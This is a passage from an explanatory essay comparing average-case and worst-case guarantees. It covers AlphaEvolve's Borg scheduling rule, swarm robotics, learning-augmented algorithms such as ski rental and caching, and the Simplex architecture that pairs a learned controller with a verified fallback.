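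(5 + 16/(1 − λ)) / √T

after T rounds, where λ is close to 1 if the network is poorly connected. With λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, the formula gives 165/√10, or about 52. Since regret cannot exceed 1 anyway, the guarantee is empty, and it stays empty for the first 27,225 rounds. For two agents on the same network, the published bound for a second algorithm, DOCG, is about 20 after ten rounds. It is also empty, and remains so for about 1.5 million rounds, but anyone comparing the two numbers at ten rounds would choose DOCG.

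Meunier and Hendrickx instead had a computer search for the worst case directly. The computer maximises the regret by choosing the points the agents visit and the values and slopes of the loss functions there. One set of constraints ensures that some allowed loss function fits these values and slopes, and another ensures that the points follow the algorithm's rules. Under common assumptions, this becomes a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. The method originally covered algorithms that run on one machine, and Colla and Hendrickx (2022) extended it to networks of agents in *Automatic Performance Estimation for Decentralized Optimization*.

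The published bounds for all three algorithms were at least ten times too high, and sometimes about a hundred times. Anyone choosing by them would also have picked the wrong algorithm. DOCG's computed worst case was close to 1, the maximum, and hardly depended on how well the network was connected, so in the worst case its agents seemed to gain almost nothing from communicating. This held in every run the researchers checked, up to 50 rounds, though communication may help in longer runs. The other two algorithms, DAOL and DOMD, did better and benefited from communication.

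These numerical tests were small, mostly with two agents and never more than a handful, so the excess may be different in large networks. They are a better argument against loose bounds than against worst-case analysis, since a more exact worst-case analysis exposed the problem. Meunier and Hendrickx also used this analysis to improve the algorithms, choosing step sizes that minimised the computed worst case and reduced it by up to 22% for DAOL and 12% for DOCG over ten rounds. *Accelerating Optimization and Machine Learning through Decentralization* (2026) applies the same kind of search to a method whose agents use different step sizes.

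Proved bounds are improving as well. *Optimal Regret for Communication-Efficient Decentralized Online Learning* (2026) studies agents that compress their messages to save bandwidth. The best earlier bound grew in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is small for poorly connected networks, while the theoretical minimum grows only as the fourth root of 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.01, these factors are 100 and about 3.2. A new algorithm matches the minimum, apart from logarithmic factors. Until bounds are this tight, a difference between two algorithms' guarantees may reflect only how well each algorithm was analyzed.

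### Small gains across a whole data-centre fleet

Google's data centres use a rule that nobody proved optimal but that saves a great deal of computing capacity. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's machines, has to avoid stranding resources. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are free, no new job can use those processors. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how an AI system of the same name found a better rule for choosing machines. The system uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, tests each version automatically and builds on the versions that score best.

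The rule it found fits on one line. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg, which also weighs other objectives, prefers the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to at least 2, and reach 2 only when c equals m, so they favour machines whose free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs.

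Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. One machine has 8 cores and 32 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 8 cores and 160 GB free, so m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The rule picks the first machine, which has 4 cores and 16 GB left after the job starts, enough for another identical job. The second would have had 4 cores and 144 GB left, and much of that memory might have gone unused.

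Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator, first on records of past workloads and then on recent workloads not used in the search. It outperformed the existing rule, so they deployed it across the fleet. Later measurements agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. This small gain matters in a large fleet, where it amounts to 7,000 machines for every million. By May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

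The engineers had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose machines by trial and error. They preferred AlphaEvolve's code partly because it performed better. But Novikov and colleagues also stress that people can read, debug, predict and deploy it easily, which they call essential for a system this important. Vásárhelyi wanted much the same from central control of drones. A rule that a machine found by testing average performance can be as easy to inspect as one a person wrote.

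Borg also limits the harm the rule can do. It first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the rule only ranks those. A bad score can waste capacity, but it cannot send a job to a machine that is unable to run it. Nobody has proved how much capacity the rule might waste on an unusual mix of jobs, so only the correctness of each placement is guaranteed, and its efficiency has to be measured. Similarly, AlphaEvolve changed how a program splits up large matrix multiplications without changing the mathematical operation itself. The new rule made the program 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

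A second rule on Borg does rely on a learned model. Virtual machines share physical ones, and if those on the same host all finish at about the same time, the host becomes completely free. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a scheduler that predicts when each virtual machine will finish and keeps updating the prediction. A virtual machine first expected to last 0.2 days may be expected to last another four days if it is still running after a day. These updates let the scheduler correct early mistakes, so it depends less on an accurate first prediction. Database researchers have pursued similar savings with learned indexes, in which a model predicts where to find a record.

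Finding such rules used to take specialists, but it is getting easier. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models a single prompt describing a standard operations problem in managing stock, controlling a network of queues or choosing which products to offer. In the harder version, the model was given only the type of problem and broad ranges for its parameters, and had to write an algorithm before seeing any of the test cases. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all of them. Performance had improved sharply between models released less than eight months apart. Such test scores can hide rare failures, but they make it harder to justify keeping a conventional rule just because it is familiar.

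### What decentralised systems do well

Supporters of decentralised systems make a related argument. If each part acts on local information, no central controller has to collect everything and risk being overloaded as the system grows. Each part can respond to local changes immediately, and if some fail, the rest can continue. The most successful example is the internet, whose networks choose routes from what their neighbours announce, without a central computer directing the traffic.

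Decentralisation can greatly reduce the chance of losing a mission while barely changing the average number of working robots, which is the reverse of its usual reputation. Suppose a mission needs 90 of its 100 robots, and each robot has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that more than ten fail is below one in 100 million. If all the robots also depend on a single controller that has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing the mission rises to about one in 100. The average number of working robots is about 99 without the controller and 98 with it. The advantage of decentralisation depends on independent failures, and would vanish if a software fault stopped every robot at once.

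Such swarms suit space because a signal from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, which is too long for an operator to correct a robot there and prevent a collision. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Comprehensive review of swarm intelligence for space robotics*, see decentralised coordination as a way to make groups of space robots scalable, robust and adaptive.

On Earth, however, robot swarms are rarely used outside the laboratory. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), a review from the Université libre de Bruxelles, reports no known commercial or industrial deployment as of June 2025. The large drone fleets that make money mostly fly centrally planned shows. Part of the reason is that researchers need many robots, so they buy cheap ones with noisy sensors and unreliable motors, and then simplify the tasks. In foraging experiments, which are supposed to represent warehouse work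 or rescue missions, the robots typically don't carry real objects. Laboratory swarms are also dense, while many proposed uses would spread robots thinly over a large area.

The review also questions these advantages. Researchers often assume, without checking, that a swarm will scale and tolerate faults because it is decentralised, but recent experiments have found limits to scaling even in swarms designed for it. Regulators are also reluctant to allow swarms, partly because a swarm's behaviour is hard to predict or explain, and drone swarms usually need special waivers to fly.

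*Towards applied swarm robotics* still identifies commercial potential in less pure swarms. In a warehouse, for instance, a central system could lead robots that sort out local details among themselves. A swarm could also explore a disaster site and pass a rough map to human rescuers, who would decide what to do. This division of labour is close to the one Vásárhelyi recommends for drones. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much to leave to the individual robots, and so far swarm researchers have much less experience with paying customers to support their side.

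### Adversaries, irreversible harm and changed conditions

Average performance is a poor guide when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can send the rare bad ones every time. Smoothed analysis helps only if the noise is added after the attacker's choice. A solver can add this noise itself by randomly shifting the limits of a linear program, which is safer than relying on errors in the data. Decentralised systems are also vulnerable because an attacker can join them. The Brussels review warns that hostile robots could infiltrate a swarm, or that someone could capture a robot to get at its data. Researchers have proposed defences based on blockchains, but none has a solid record in real-world use.

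The size of the possible harm matters as much as its cause. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule saves 0.7% of Google's computing, or about two and a half days' worth a year. If it stopped the whole fleet for three days, it would lose more computing than it saved that year. That is unlikely, because Borg restricts what the rule can do and engineers can go back to the old one. A slow run of the simplex method is also easy to deal with, because the user can stop it and try an interior-point method. The irreversible failures that Askell and Christiano had in mind have no such remedy, and a designer who knows only a system's average performance cannot tell how likely they are.

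A good average may also disappear when conditions change. The simplex method has been used for decades on problems from many industries, so its speed is unlikely to depend on one kind of input. AlphaEvolve's rule has a much narrower record, because Google tailored it to its own workloads and machines. A new mix of jobs could reduce the 0.7% or turn it into a loss, although Google would probably notice, since it can measure stranded capacity directly. Swarm researchers have found that a pattern of random movement that works well on Kilobots, which are small and very simple robots, performs poorly on the more capable E-Pucks. So testing on a real robot is not enough if the swarm will eventually use a different one.

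## The case for using predictions with a limit on the loss

An algorithm that does well on average is easier to accept if someone can prove a limit on its losses when conditions change. Theorists have studied such guarantees since about 2018 under the names "algorithms with predictions" and "learning-augmented algorithms". A learned model predicts something about the future, and a conventional algorithm uses the prediction without assuming that it is right. A proof limits how badly the algorithm can perform, even if the prediction is as misleading as possible. Nobody has to verify the model, because the proof covers every prediction it could make. Introsort also limits its losses, but it does so by counting its own splits rather than by restricting its use of a prediction.

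Most of this work concerns online problems, in which an algorithm has to act before it has seen the whole input. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, the largest ratio, over all inputs, of the algorithm's cost to the best cost possible with full knowledge of the future. If the ratio is 2, the algorithm's cost is never more than twice the best possible. An algorithm that uses predictions has two such ratios. Consistency is the competitive ratio when the prediction is right, and the robustness bound is the competitive ratio when the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong. Smaller is better for both. Smoothness describes how the ratio grows as the prediction gets worse.

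### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100. A skier who knew the season's length would buy on the first day if it lasted 100 days or more and only rent otherwise, so the lowest possible cost is the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller. Companies face a similar choice between renting cloud servers and buying their own.

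Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the season ends before day 100, the skier pays the optimum. Otherwise the skier pays 99 + 100 = 199, just under twice the optimum. Buying on any other day has a worse worst case, because the season may end that same day. A skier who buys on day 50 may pay 149 for skiing that could have cost 50, and one who waits until day 200 may pay 299 instead of 100.

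Suppose a model predicts the length of the season from weather forecasts. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, first presented in 2018, begin with a skier who follows the model blindly. The skier buys on the first day if the model predicts at least 100 days, and otherwise never buys. This has a consistency of 1, the best possible. But if the model predicts a short season and the skier skis for 10,000 days, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100, and a longer season would make the ratio even worse.

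To limit the loss, Kumar and colleagues introduce a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. Write B for the price of the skis. If the model predicts a long season, the skier buys on day λB instead of the first day. If it predicts a short one, the skier buys on day B/λ instead of never. With λ = 0.5 and B = 100, these are days 50 and 200, and the costs are:

| Prediction | True season | Rule with λ = 0.5 | Buying on day 100 | Best possible |
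|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days or more | 149 | 199 | 100 |
| Long | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 50 |
| Short | 50 days | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short | 200 days or more | 299 | 199 | 100 |

The general bounds come from the same four cases. If the prediction is for a long season, the skier pays at most λB in rent and B for the skis, or (1 + λ)B in total. If the prediction is right, the best possible cost is B, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. If it is wrong, the ratio is highest when the season ends on day λB, just after the purchase. Renting throughout would have cost λB, so the ratio is (1 + λ)B / λB = 1 + 1/λ.

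If a prediction of a short season is correct, the skier only rents and pays the optimum. If it is wrong, the skier pays at most B/λ in rent plus B for the skis. Buying at once would have cost B, so the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ. The rule therefore has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness bound of 1 + 1/λ. These are 1.5 and 3 for λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 for λ = 0.1. Setting λ to 1 gives back the rule of buying on day 100.

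The rule is also smooth. If the prediction is off by η days and the best possible cost is OPT, the ratio is at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) OPT).

For example, suppose the model predicts 110 days, the season lasts 90 and λ is 0.5. The skier pays 149 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.66, which is within the bound of about 1.94.

Choosing the purchase day at random, from a suitable distribution, improves both guarantees. With λ = 0.5 and B = 100, consistency falls to about 1.27 and the robustness bound to about 2.6. These ratios use the expected cost over the random draw, so the cost in a particular season may be higher. Kumar and colleagues later corrected the robustness bound in the 2018 version of the paper, which was too low by a factor of 1 + 1/B, or 1% here.

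### How often the prediction must be right

These ratios compare the skier with perfect foresight, but a designer also needs to know whether the prediction improves on the baseline. Suppose the model always predicts a long season, and the true season lasts either 50 days or at least 100. The rule with λ = 0.5 costs 149 either way. Buying on day 100 costs 199 in a long season and 50 in a short one. If the prediction is right with probability p, the baseline costs an average of

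199p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 149p.

This is more than 149 only if p is above 99/149, so the prediction has to be right about two times in three to lower the average cost. If it is right only half the time, the skier pays 149 with the prediction and an average of 124.5 without it, even though the robustness bound still holds.

Following the model blindly would cost even less on average in this example. Buying on the first day costs 100 in either season, which beats the baseline if the prediction is right slightly more than one time in three. A skier who waits until day 50 pays an extra 49 for protection against much shorter seasons, which never occur here. If some seasons lasted a single day, waiting would be cheaper on average than buying at once only if those seasons made up more than about a third of the total.

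The best λ therefore depends on how often the model errs and in which direction. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that the designer has to fix λ before the error is known. An algorithm that adjusts its trust in the predictions as it runs needs some early sign of the error and a separate proof. The guarantee holds for any predictor, but choosing a good λ requires the same kind of evidence about typical inputs that people who favor average performance already rely on.

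### Why the trade-off is unavoidable

No purchase rule can avoid the trade-off. Suppose the model predicts a long season and the skier wants a consistency of 1 + λ. The total bill in a long season must stay below (1 + λ)B, so the skier has to buy by about day λB. Until then, the skier cannot tell a long season from one that is about to end. If the season ends on the day of the purchase, the skier has paid the full price of the skis in a season of at most about λB days, so the ratio is at least 1 + 1/λ, apart from rounding. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that the trade-offs for both fixed and random purchase days are the best possible.

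Wei and Zhang also studied how to schedule jobs of unknown length so that the sum of their completion times is low. Running all the jobs at equal speed has a competitive ratio of 2. Kumar and colleagues had proposed using a share s of the processor's time to run the jobs in order of predicted length, shortest first, and dividing the rest equally among all the jobs. Since each part runs at a fixed fraction of full speed, the consistency is 1/s and the robustness bound is 2/(1 − s), or 1.25 and 10 for s = 0.8. Wei and Zhang showed that this trade-off can be improved, and found the best possible trade-off for two jobs.

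The ski-rental trade-off also appears in more complex problems. In online vertex cover, for example, the junctions of a road network appear one at a time, and a planner must place monitors so that every road has one at an end. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (Lu, Ren and Liu, 2026) studies a version in which the planner receives advice, for each new junction, to monitor either the junction itself or all its neighbours. Either choice covers the new roads, so bad advice can waste money but cannot leave a road unmonitored. For general networks, the best deterministic algorithm again has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness bound of 1 + 1/λ.

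The tradeoff is milder in caching, where an algorithm can limit the loss and still match the ideal policy when its predictions are perfect. The ideal policy evicts the block whose next request is furthest in the future, and a learned model can predict these times. A policy that always follows the predictions has a consistency of 1 but no robustness bound. Zhao and colleagues describe a method called Guard that keeps the consistency of 1 and adds a robustness bound of about 17 for a cache of 1,000 blocks. The best possible bound without predictions is about 7.5 for a cache of that size. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) aims to get close to that optimum while still using the predictions.

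One reason for the difference is that a cache can reload a wrongly evicted block after a single miss, while the skier cannot return the skis. Limiting the loss therefore gives up the least performance where mistakes are easy to undo, but in the cases that worry Askell and Christiano, they are hard to undo.

### Buying electricity and reserving a machine

Two papers from autumn 2026 describe problems in which the trade-off is much harsher than in ski rental. In *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026) consider a large consumer that must buy a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline. In each of T periods, the buyer sees the current price and decides how much to buy. Many commercial bills also include a charge for peak demand, so the buyer pays an additional C times its largest single purchase. Buying everything in the cheapest period may therefore be a mistake.

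If prices always lie between L and U, one unit costs at least L + C/T. The difficulty of the problem depends on κ = U/(L + C/T), the ratio of the highest price to this minimum cost. Without predictions, Bibbens and colleagues give an algorithm that costs at most 2√κ times the optimum, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With predictions, an algorithm whose consistency is close to 1 cannot have a robustness bound below about κ/12. For κ = 10,000, the algorithm without predictions is guaranteed to cost at most 200 times the optimum, while an algorithm with near-perfect consistency cannot guarantee less than about 833 times.

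The proof again compares two futures that begin identically. In both, the price is moderate for the first half of the periods, when buying everything would cost about U/2, and the advice is to do so. In one future the price then jumps to U, so the advice was right. Near-perfect consistency limits the total cost to about U/2, and every unit not yet bought costs U, so the buyer must already have bought at least half. In the other future the price falls to L. The early purchases cost at least U/4, while waiting would have cost at most 3(L + C/T). The ratio of these bounds is κ/12.

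The result is less alarming for moderate price ranges. When κ is below 576, κ/12 is smaller than 2√κ, so the proof doesn't rule out near-perfect consistency with the same guarantee as before. A weighted average of the advised purchases and the cautious ones always includes a fixed fraction of the advice's peak, and its robustness bound can grow in proportion to T. The better algorithm keeps a running total of what the advice has cost and stops following it when the total reaches a budget. In tests on past prices from four US grid regions, with day-ahead prices as the predictions, algorithms that used advice came within about 20% of the optimal cost on average.

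*Online Interval Selection with Binary Predictions* (Han, 2026) studies reservations for a single resource, such as a computer. Requests for time slots arrive in any order, and the operator must accept or reject each one immediately. The operator may later cancel an accepted request, but cannot recall a rejected or cancelled one. The operator tries to fill as much time as possible. Each request comes with a label that predicts whether it belongs to the best final schedule.

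An operator who accepts exactly the requests labelled "yes" achieves 100% of the optimum when the labels are perfect. If every label is "no", the operator accepts nothing, so the loss has no bound. Han proves that this operator, unlike the skier, cannot give up only a little of the 100% in return for protection that holds on every run. Any algorithm with a finite robustness bound, however weak, has a consistency of at least 2.618, so even with perfect labels it guarantees no more than 38% of the optimum. The best guarantee without labels is about 24%.

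The problem is hard because the requests may stop at any moment. Suppose a long request labelled "no" arrives first. The operator must accept it, because it may be the last. Then many very short requests labelled "yes" arrive for the same period. To accept the first short request, the operator would have to cancel the long one, and would be left with almost nothing if no more requests came. A robust algorithm therefore rejects the short requests, even though together they may fill nearly the whole period and belong to the best schedule. Han's own algorithm reaches the limit of 2.618 but guarantees only 9% of the optimum when the labels are wrong.

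An operator who only needs a guarantee on the average can avoid this limit by choosing a rule at random at the start. For example, the operator can follow the labels with a probability of 56% and otherwise use the best rule that ignores them. The expected result is then at least 67% of the optimum if the labels are perfect and at least 10% if they are arbitrary. But if all the labels are "no", the operator still accepts nothing in 56% of runs. An opponent who can see the operator's decisions and adapt the requests to them can also make the expected loss unbounded.

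Han also ran tests on job records from two supercomputers. With labels from a simple learned model, the robust algorithm achieved 94.6% of the optimum on one set of records and 89.7% on the other, while the rule that ignores labels achieved 96.9% and 91.3%. The learned labels were poor because the model mostly output "no". But even when the labels were perfect except for a few artificial errors, Han's algorithm beat the rule by only about a quarter of a percentage point on one set and half a point on the other. A conventional rule with a guarantee of 24% already achieved more than 90% on these records, so predictions could add little.

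### Predictions that are almost right

Researchers often look for Pareto-optimal algorithms, in which neither consistency nor the robustness bound can be improved without weakening the other. Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning Augmented Algorithms*, found that some of these algorithms are brittle, meaning that their performance can collapse after an imperceptibly small prediction error. The consistency of a brittle algorithm therefore describes its performance only when the forecast is exactly right, which almost never happens in practice.

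Benomar and Perchet (2025) give an example in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. A seller with one item sees a series of prices and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. If the seller rejects all the earlier prices, they must take the last one. A model predicts the highest price, and the seller uses a Pareto-optimal algorithm that guarantees, say, at least a twentieth of the actual highest price. Suppose the model predicts 20, so the algorithm accepts nothing below 20. If the highest price is 20, the seller gets it. If the first price is 19.99, the highest in the series, and the last is 1, the seller rejects 19.99 and ends up with 1. A prediction error of 0.01 has reduced the result from the best possible to the guaranteed minimum.

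Benomar and Perchet remove this sudden drop in performance by making part of the decision random. Elenter and colleagues instead let the user specify how performance should decline as the error grows. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) showed that for a single item, an algorithm can be both smooth and Pareto-optimal without any randomness. But if the seller may sell a fraction at each price, every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle, so making an algorithm smooth weakens one of the other guarantees. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), avoiding brittleness can also make an algorithm worse over a wide range of errors, notably when the prediction is very accurate.

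In ski rental, a change that improves one worst-case ratio without worsening the other can make the algorithm more sensitive to small prediction errors. When the model predicts a short season, the rule with λ = 0.5 has the skier wait until day 200 to buy. Buying on day 100 instead costs the same if the prediction is right and lowers the worst ratio from 2.99 to 1.99. But if the model predicts 99 days and the season lasts 101, the skier who waits pays 101, and the one who buys on day 100 pays 199. Neither consistency nor the robustness bound measures the protection that waiting gives against small errors.

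Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, try to make better use of each prediction while controlling this problem. Consistency and robustness are ordinarily worst cases over all the predictions a model might make, but Li and colleagues calculate both separately for each predicted value and choose the best trade-off for that value. They also replace consistency with a version that allows an error of up to ε, so performance that disappears when the forecast is slightly off no longer counts in a design's favor. The designer must then choose ε, which again requires some knowledge of the predictor.

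### Learning the best average within a guarantee

Consistency also doesn't measure how well an algorithm does on typical inputs, because it is the worst result among all inputs with correct predictions. Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Online Smoothed Demand Management*, argue that operators want good average performance, and should prefer an algorithm that does well in practice to one with better consistency in theory. They therefore keep the robustness bound, drop consistency and use past data to improve the average directly.

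Lechowicz and colleagues use the example of a data centre with a battery that buys electricity at changing prices. Some computing work must run immediately, and some can wait until a deadline. The operator also pays a penalty for sudden changes in power use, which can destabilise the grid. A conventional algorithm called PAAD solves this problem with threshold functions, which set the highest price at which it will buy based on how much of the demand it has already covered. They proved that PAAD has the best possible competitive ratio, α.

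The proof works for any thresholds that satisfy certain inequalities. If the operator accepts a weaker ratio ρ, many more thresholds satisfy them. A second system, PALD, searches among these for the ones that perform best on past data. If training produces thresholds that violate the inequalities, the program replaces them with the nearest ones that satisfy them. In one version, a neural network chooses thresholds from the time, the month and price forecasts, and its last layer makes the same correction, so the guarantee holds whatever the network has learned.

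Lechowicz and colleagues simulated 1,200 cases with Californian electricity prices from 2024 and the workload of an Alibaba data centre. PAAD cost 1.65 times the optimum on average and at most 2.3 times in 95% of cases. PALD with the neural network was 32.8% better on average, at about 1.1 times the optimum, and 31.6% better at the 95th percentile. It was nearly optimal in about half the cases. A simpler version, which learned one set of thresholds for each month, improved the average by only 12.7%, so much of the gain came from adapting to circumstances.

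The method therefore improved both the average and the ordinary bad cases, but its worst-case guarantee was much weaker, with ρ five times α in these tests. The researchers also capped prices at their 99.9th percentile to remove outliers. The results therefore show how much a looser guarantee can improve performance on fairly ordinary days, but they provide little evidence about the extreme prices for which an operator would want the guarantee. The proof covers those prices only up to the maximum the operator assumed in advance.

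### Guarantees for components and for whole systems

A data centre may use one prediction to choose how to run a database query, another to schedule the resulting work and a third to manage the cache. Even if each component has a robustness bound, the whole system may have none. A component's competitive ratio compares its performance with the best possible performance on the input it received, and an earlier component may have made that input much worse than necessary. If a query planner chooses a plan that creates ten times as much work as necessary, a scheduler that handles this work optimally has a ratio of 1, but the query is still slow.

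Zhao and colleagues give conditions under which guarantees do combine. Suppose that in a chain of two components, the first can increase the best achievable cost for the second by at most a factor of d, and the second has a robustness bound of r. If the system's cost is the cost of the last step, it is at most d × r times the original optimum. With d = 10 and r = 3, the bound is 30. But d doesn't follow from the first component's consistency or robustness bound, so each connection needs a separate proof of its d.

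When the components' costs add up to the system's cost, the system's robustness bound depends partly on how the sum of the components' separate optima compares with the optimum for the whole system. For example, if that sum is at most twice the system's optimum and each component has a robustness bound of 3, the system has a bound of 6. Each component's bound must also hold for inputs that depend on what the other components have done. Zhao and colleagues present these conditions as elementary ways to clarify the problem and don't offer a general method for obtaining a guarantee for a complete system.

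The standard ratios also leave out the computation needed to make predictions. Guard adds only a constant amount of computation per cache request, not counting the predictor, whose running time could cancel the benefit of a better eviction. When a system uses predictions to set prices or route traffic, its decisions also change the data it later observes and learns from. The robustness bound for a single decision may still hold, but the predictor may become less accurate than its past record suggests.

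Adding a monitor or a fallback does not by itself provide the missing guarantee. As Zhao and colleagues explain, a monitor can respond only to losses it can observe, and helps only while the action can still be reversed. The fallback also needs its own proof, which must cover the state in which it takes over.

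## The case for a learned controller with a verified backup

A fallback protects a system only if it takes over while it can still prevent the failure. Control engineers built the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to Dantzig's simplex method, around this condition. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A monitor checks each action the controller proposes and hands control to a simple, verified fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback could not save it. Simplex usually has to prevent a physical failure such as a collision, whereas algorithms with predictions limit how much a wrong forecast can worsen performance.

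The computer scientist Lui Sha described the principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program, bubble sort, but cannot verify a faster and more complex one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and they give it a time limit. A verified checker then checks in one pass whether the output is in order. If the output is late or out of order, bubble sort sorts the items instead.

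For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while quicksort needs 28 million on average. The final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that the proof would hold even if a person did the sorting. In the worst case, though, users wait for the time limit to expire and then for bubble sort to finish.

### The switching rule

Often nobody can say whether a steering command is the right one, so a monitor can't check it the way it checks a sorted list. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would put the system in. The monitor rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other without proof that it is right.

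To apply this rule, the monitor needs the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Engineers often calculate this set as a region of attraction, the starting states from which a controller is certain to return the system to normal operation. Some safe states are not recoverable. A car 10 m from a wall and heading toward it at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

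R is the set of recoverable states, and f(x, u) is the state that follows when the system takes action u in state x. Every state in R must be safe, and the fallback's action in any state in R must lead to a state in R. At each step, the monitor carries out the learned controller's action u if f(x, u) is in R, and otherwise carries out the fallback's action.

Safety then follows by induction. The system starts in R. Whenever it is in R, the monitor either accepts an action that keeps it there or uses the fallback, which also keeps it there. The system therefore stays in R at every step. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on self-driving cars discussed below, bases its safety proof on a set of this kind.

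The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so engineers don't have to verify the network itself. A bad network makes the fallback act more often, which reduces performance but not safety. Engineers do have to get R, f and the fallback right. They also have to prevent faults in the unverified software from corrupting the monitor or the fallback, and make sure both run on time.

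### Stopping distances and margins

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes in a straight line at 5 m/s². Stopping takes v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m. If the fallback needs 0.1 s to take over, the car covers another 2 m first. The monitor can therefore let the learned controller keep the car at 20 m/s only if the obstacle is at least 42 m away.

If the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² instead, the car will cover 2.01 m in that 0.1 s and reach 20.2 m/s. It will then need 40.8 m to stop, for a total of 42.8 m. With the obstacle 42.5 m away, the monitor would accept holding the speed and reject the acceleration.

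Measurement errors widen the margin. If the distance reading may be wrong by 1 m and the speed reading by 0.5 m/s, the monitor must allow for a speed of 20.5 m/s and an obstacle 1 m closer than measured, so it has to intervene when the measured distance falls to about 45 m. Uncertainty about the road surface widens the margin more. On a wet road, braking might provide only 3 m/s² of deceleration, and stopping from 20 m/s would take 66.7 m, or 68.7 m with the delay. A monitor that cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones must always use the longer distance, so on a dry road it intervenes almost 27 m earlier than necessary.

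A wide margin can waste the learned controller's advantage even if the controller never makes a mistake. Suppose the car reliably detects obstacles only within 50 m. If the brakes are guaranteed to slow the car at 5 m/s² and the distance reading is exact, the car can drive at up to 21.9 m/s and still stop in time. If the monitor allows for braking as weak as 3 m/s² and a distance error of 1 m, the limit falls to 16.8 m/s, almost a quarter lower.

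### From flight control to neural networks

Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal controller is complex software developed for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha calls the older control laws simple largely because engineers understand them well, so confidence in this fallback comes partly from long experience.

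Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, presented Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms and keep the safety of one and the features of the other. The unverified algorithm could therefore be a neural network. Bansal and colleagues trace later versions, including Neural Simplex from 2020, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary takeovers.

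A neural network can also take much longer than usual to produce an answer. Nesti and colleagues explain that this happens because designers optimise the software and chips that run these networks for average speed. The team therefore ran the network under Linux, and the monitor and fallback under a separate operating system with predictable timing on the same chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer among several operating systems, kept the two apart. The fallback can still act if the network's answer is late or an attacker takes over the Linux side.

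Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They could calculate a region of attraction for the pendulum. For systems like the rover, where it is hard to write equations that include every hazard, they recommend simpler limits on speed and distance to obstacles.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, such as large models that process both images and language. The researchers want to assure the whole system instead of making the model its trusted core, because formal verification scales badly to models this large.

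### A delivery robot and the limits of its model

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states while the system runs or in advance. A calculation during operation works out, at each step, every path the system might take from its current state. It avoids needless caution by ignoring conditions that don't apply at the moment, but it may not finish before the next action is due. If engineers calculate the region of recoverable states in advance, the monitor only has to look up whether a state is in that region. However, the region has to work in all conditions, so it is smaller and the fallback takes over earlier.

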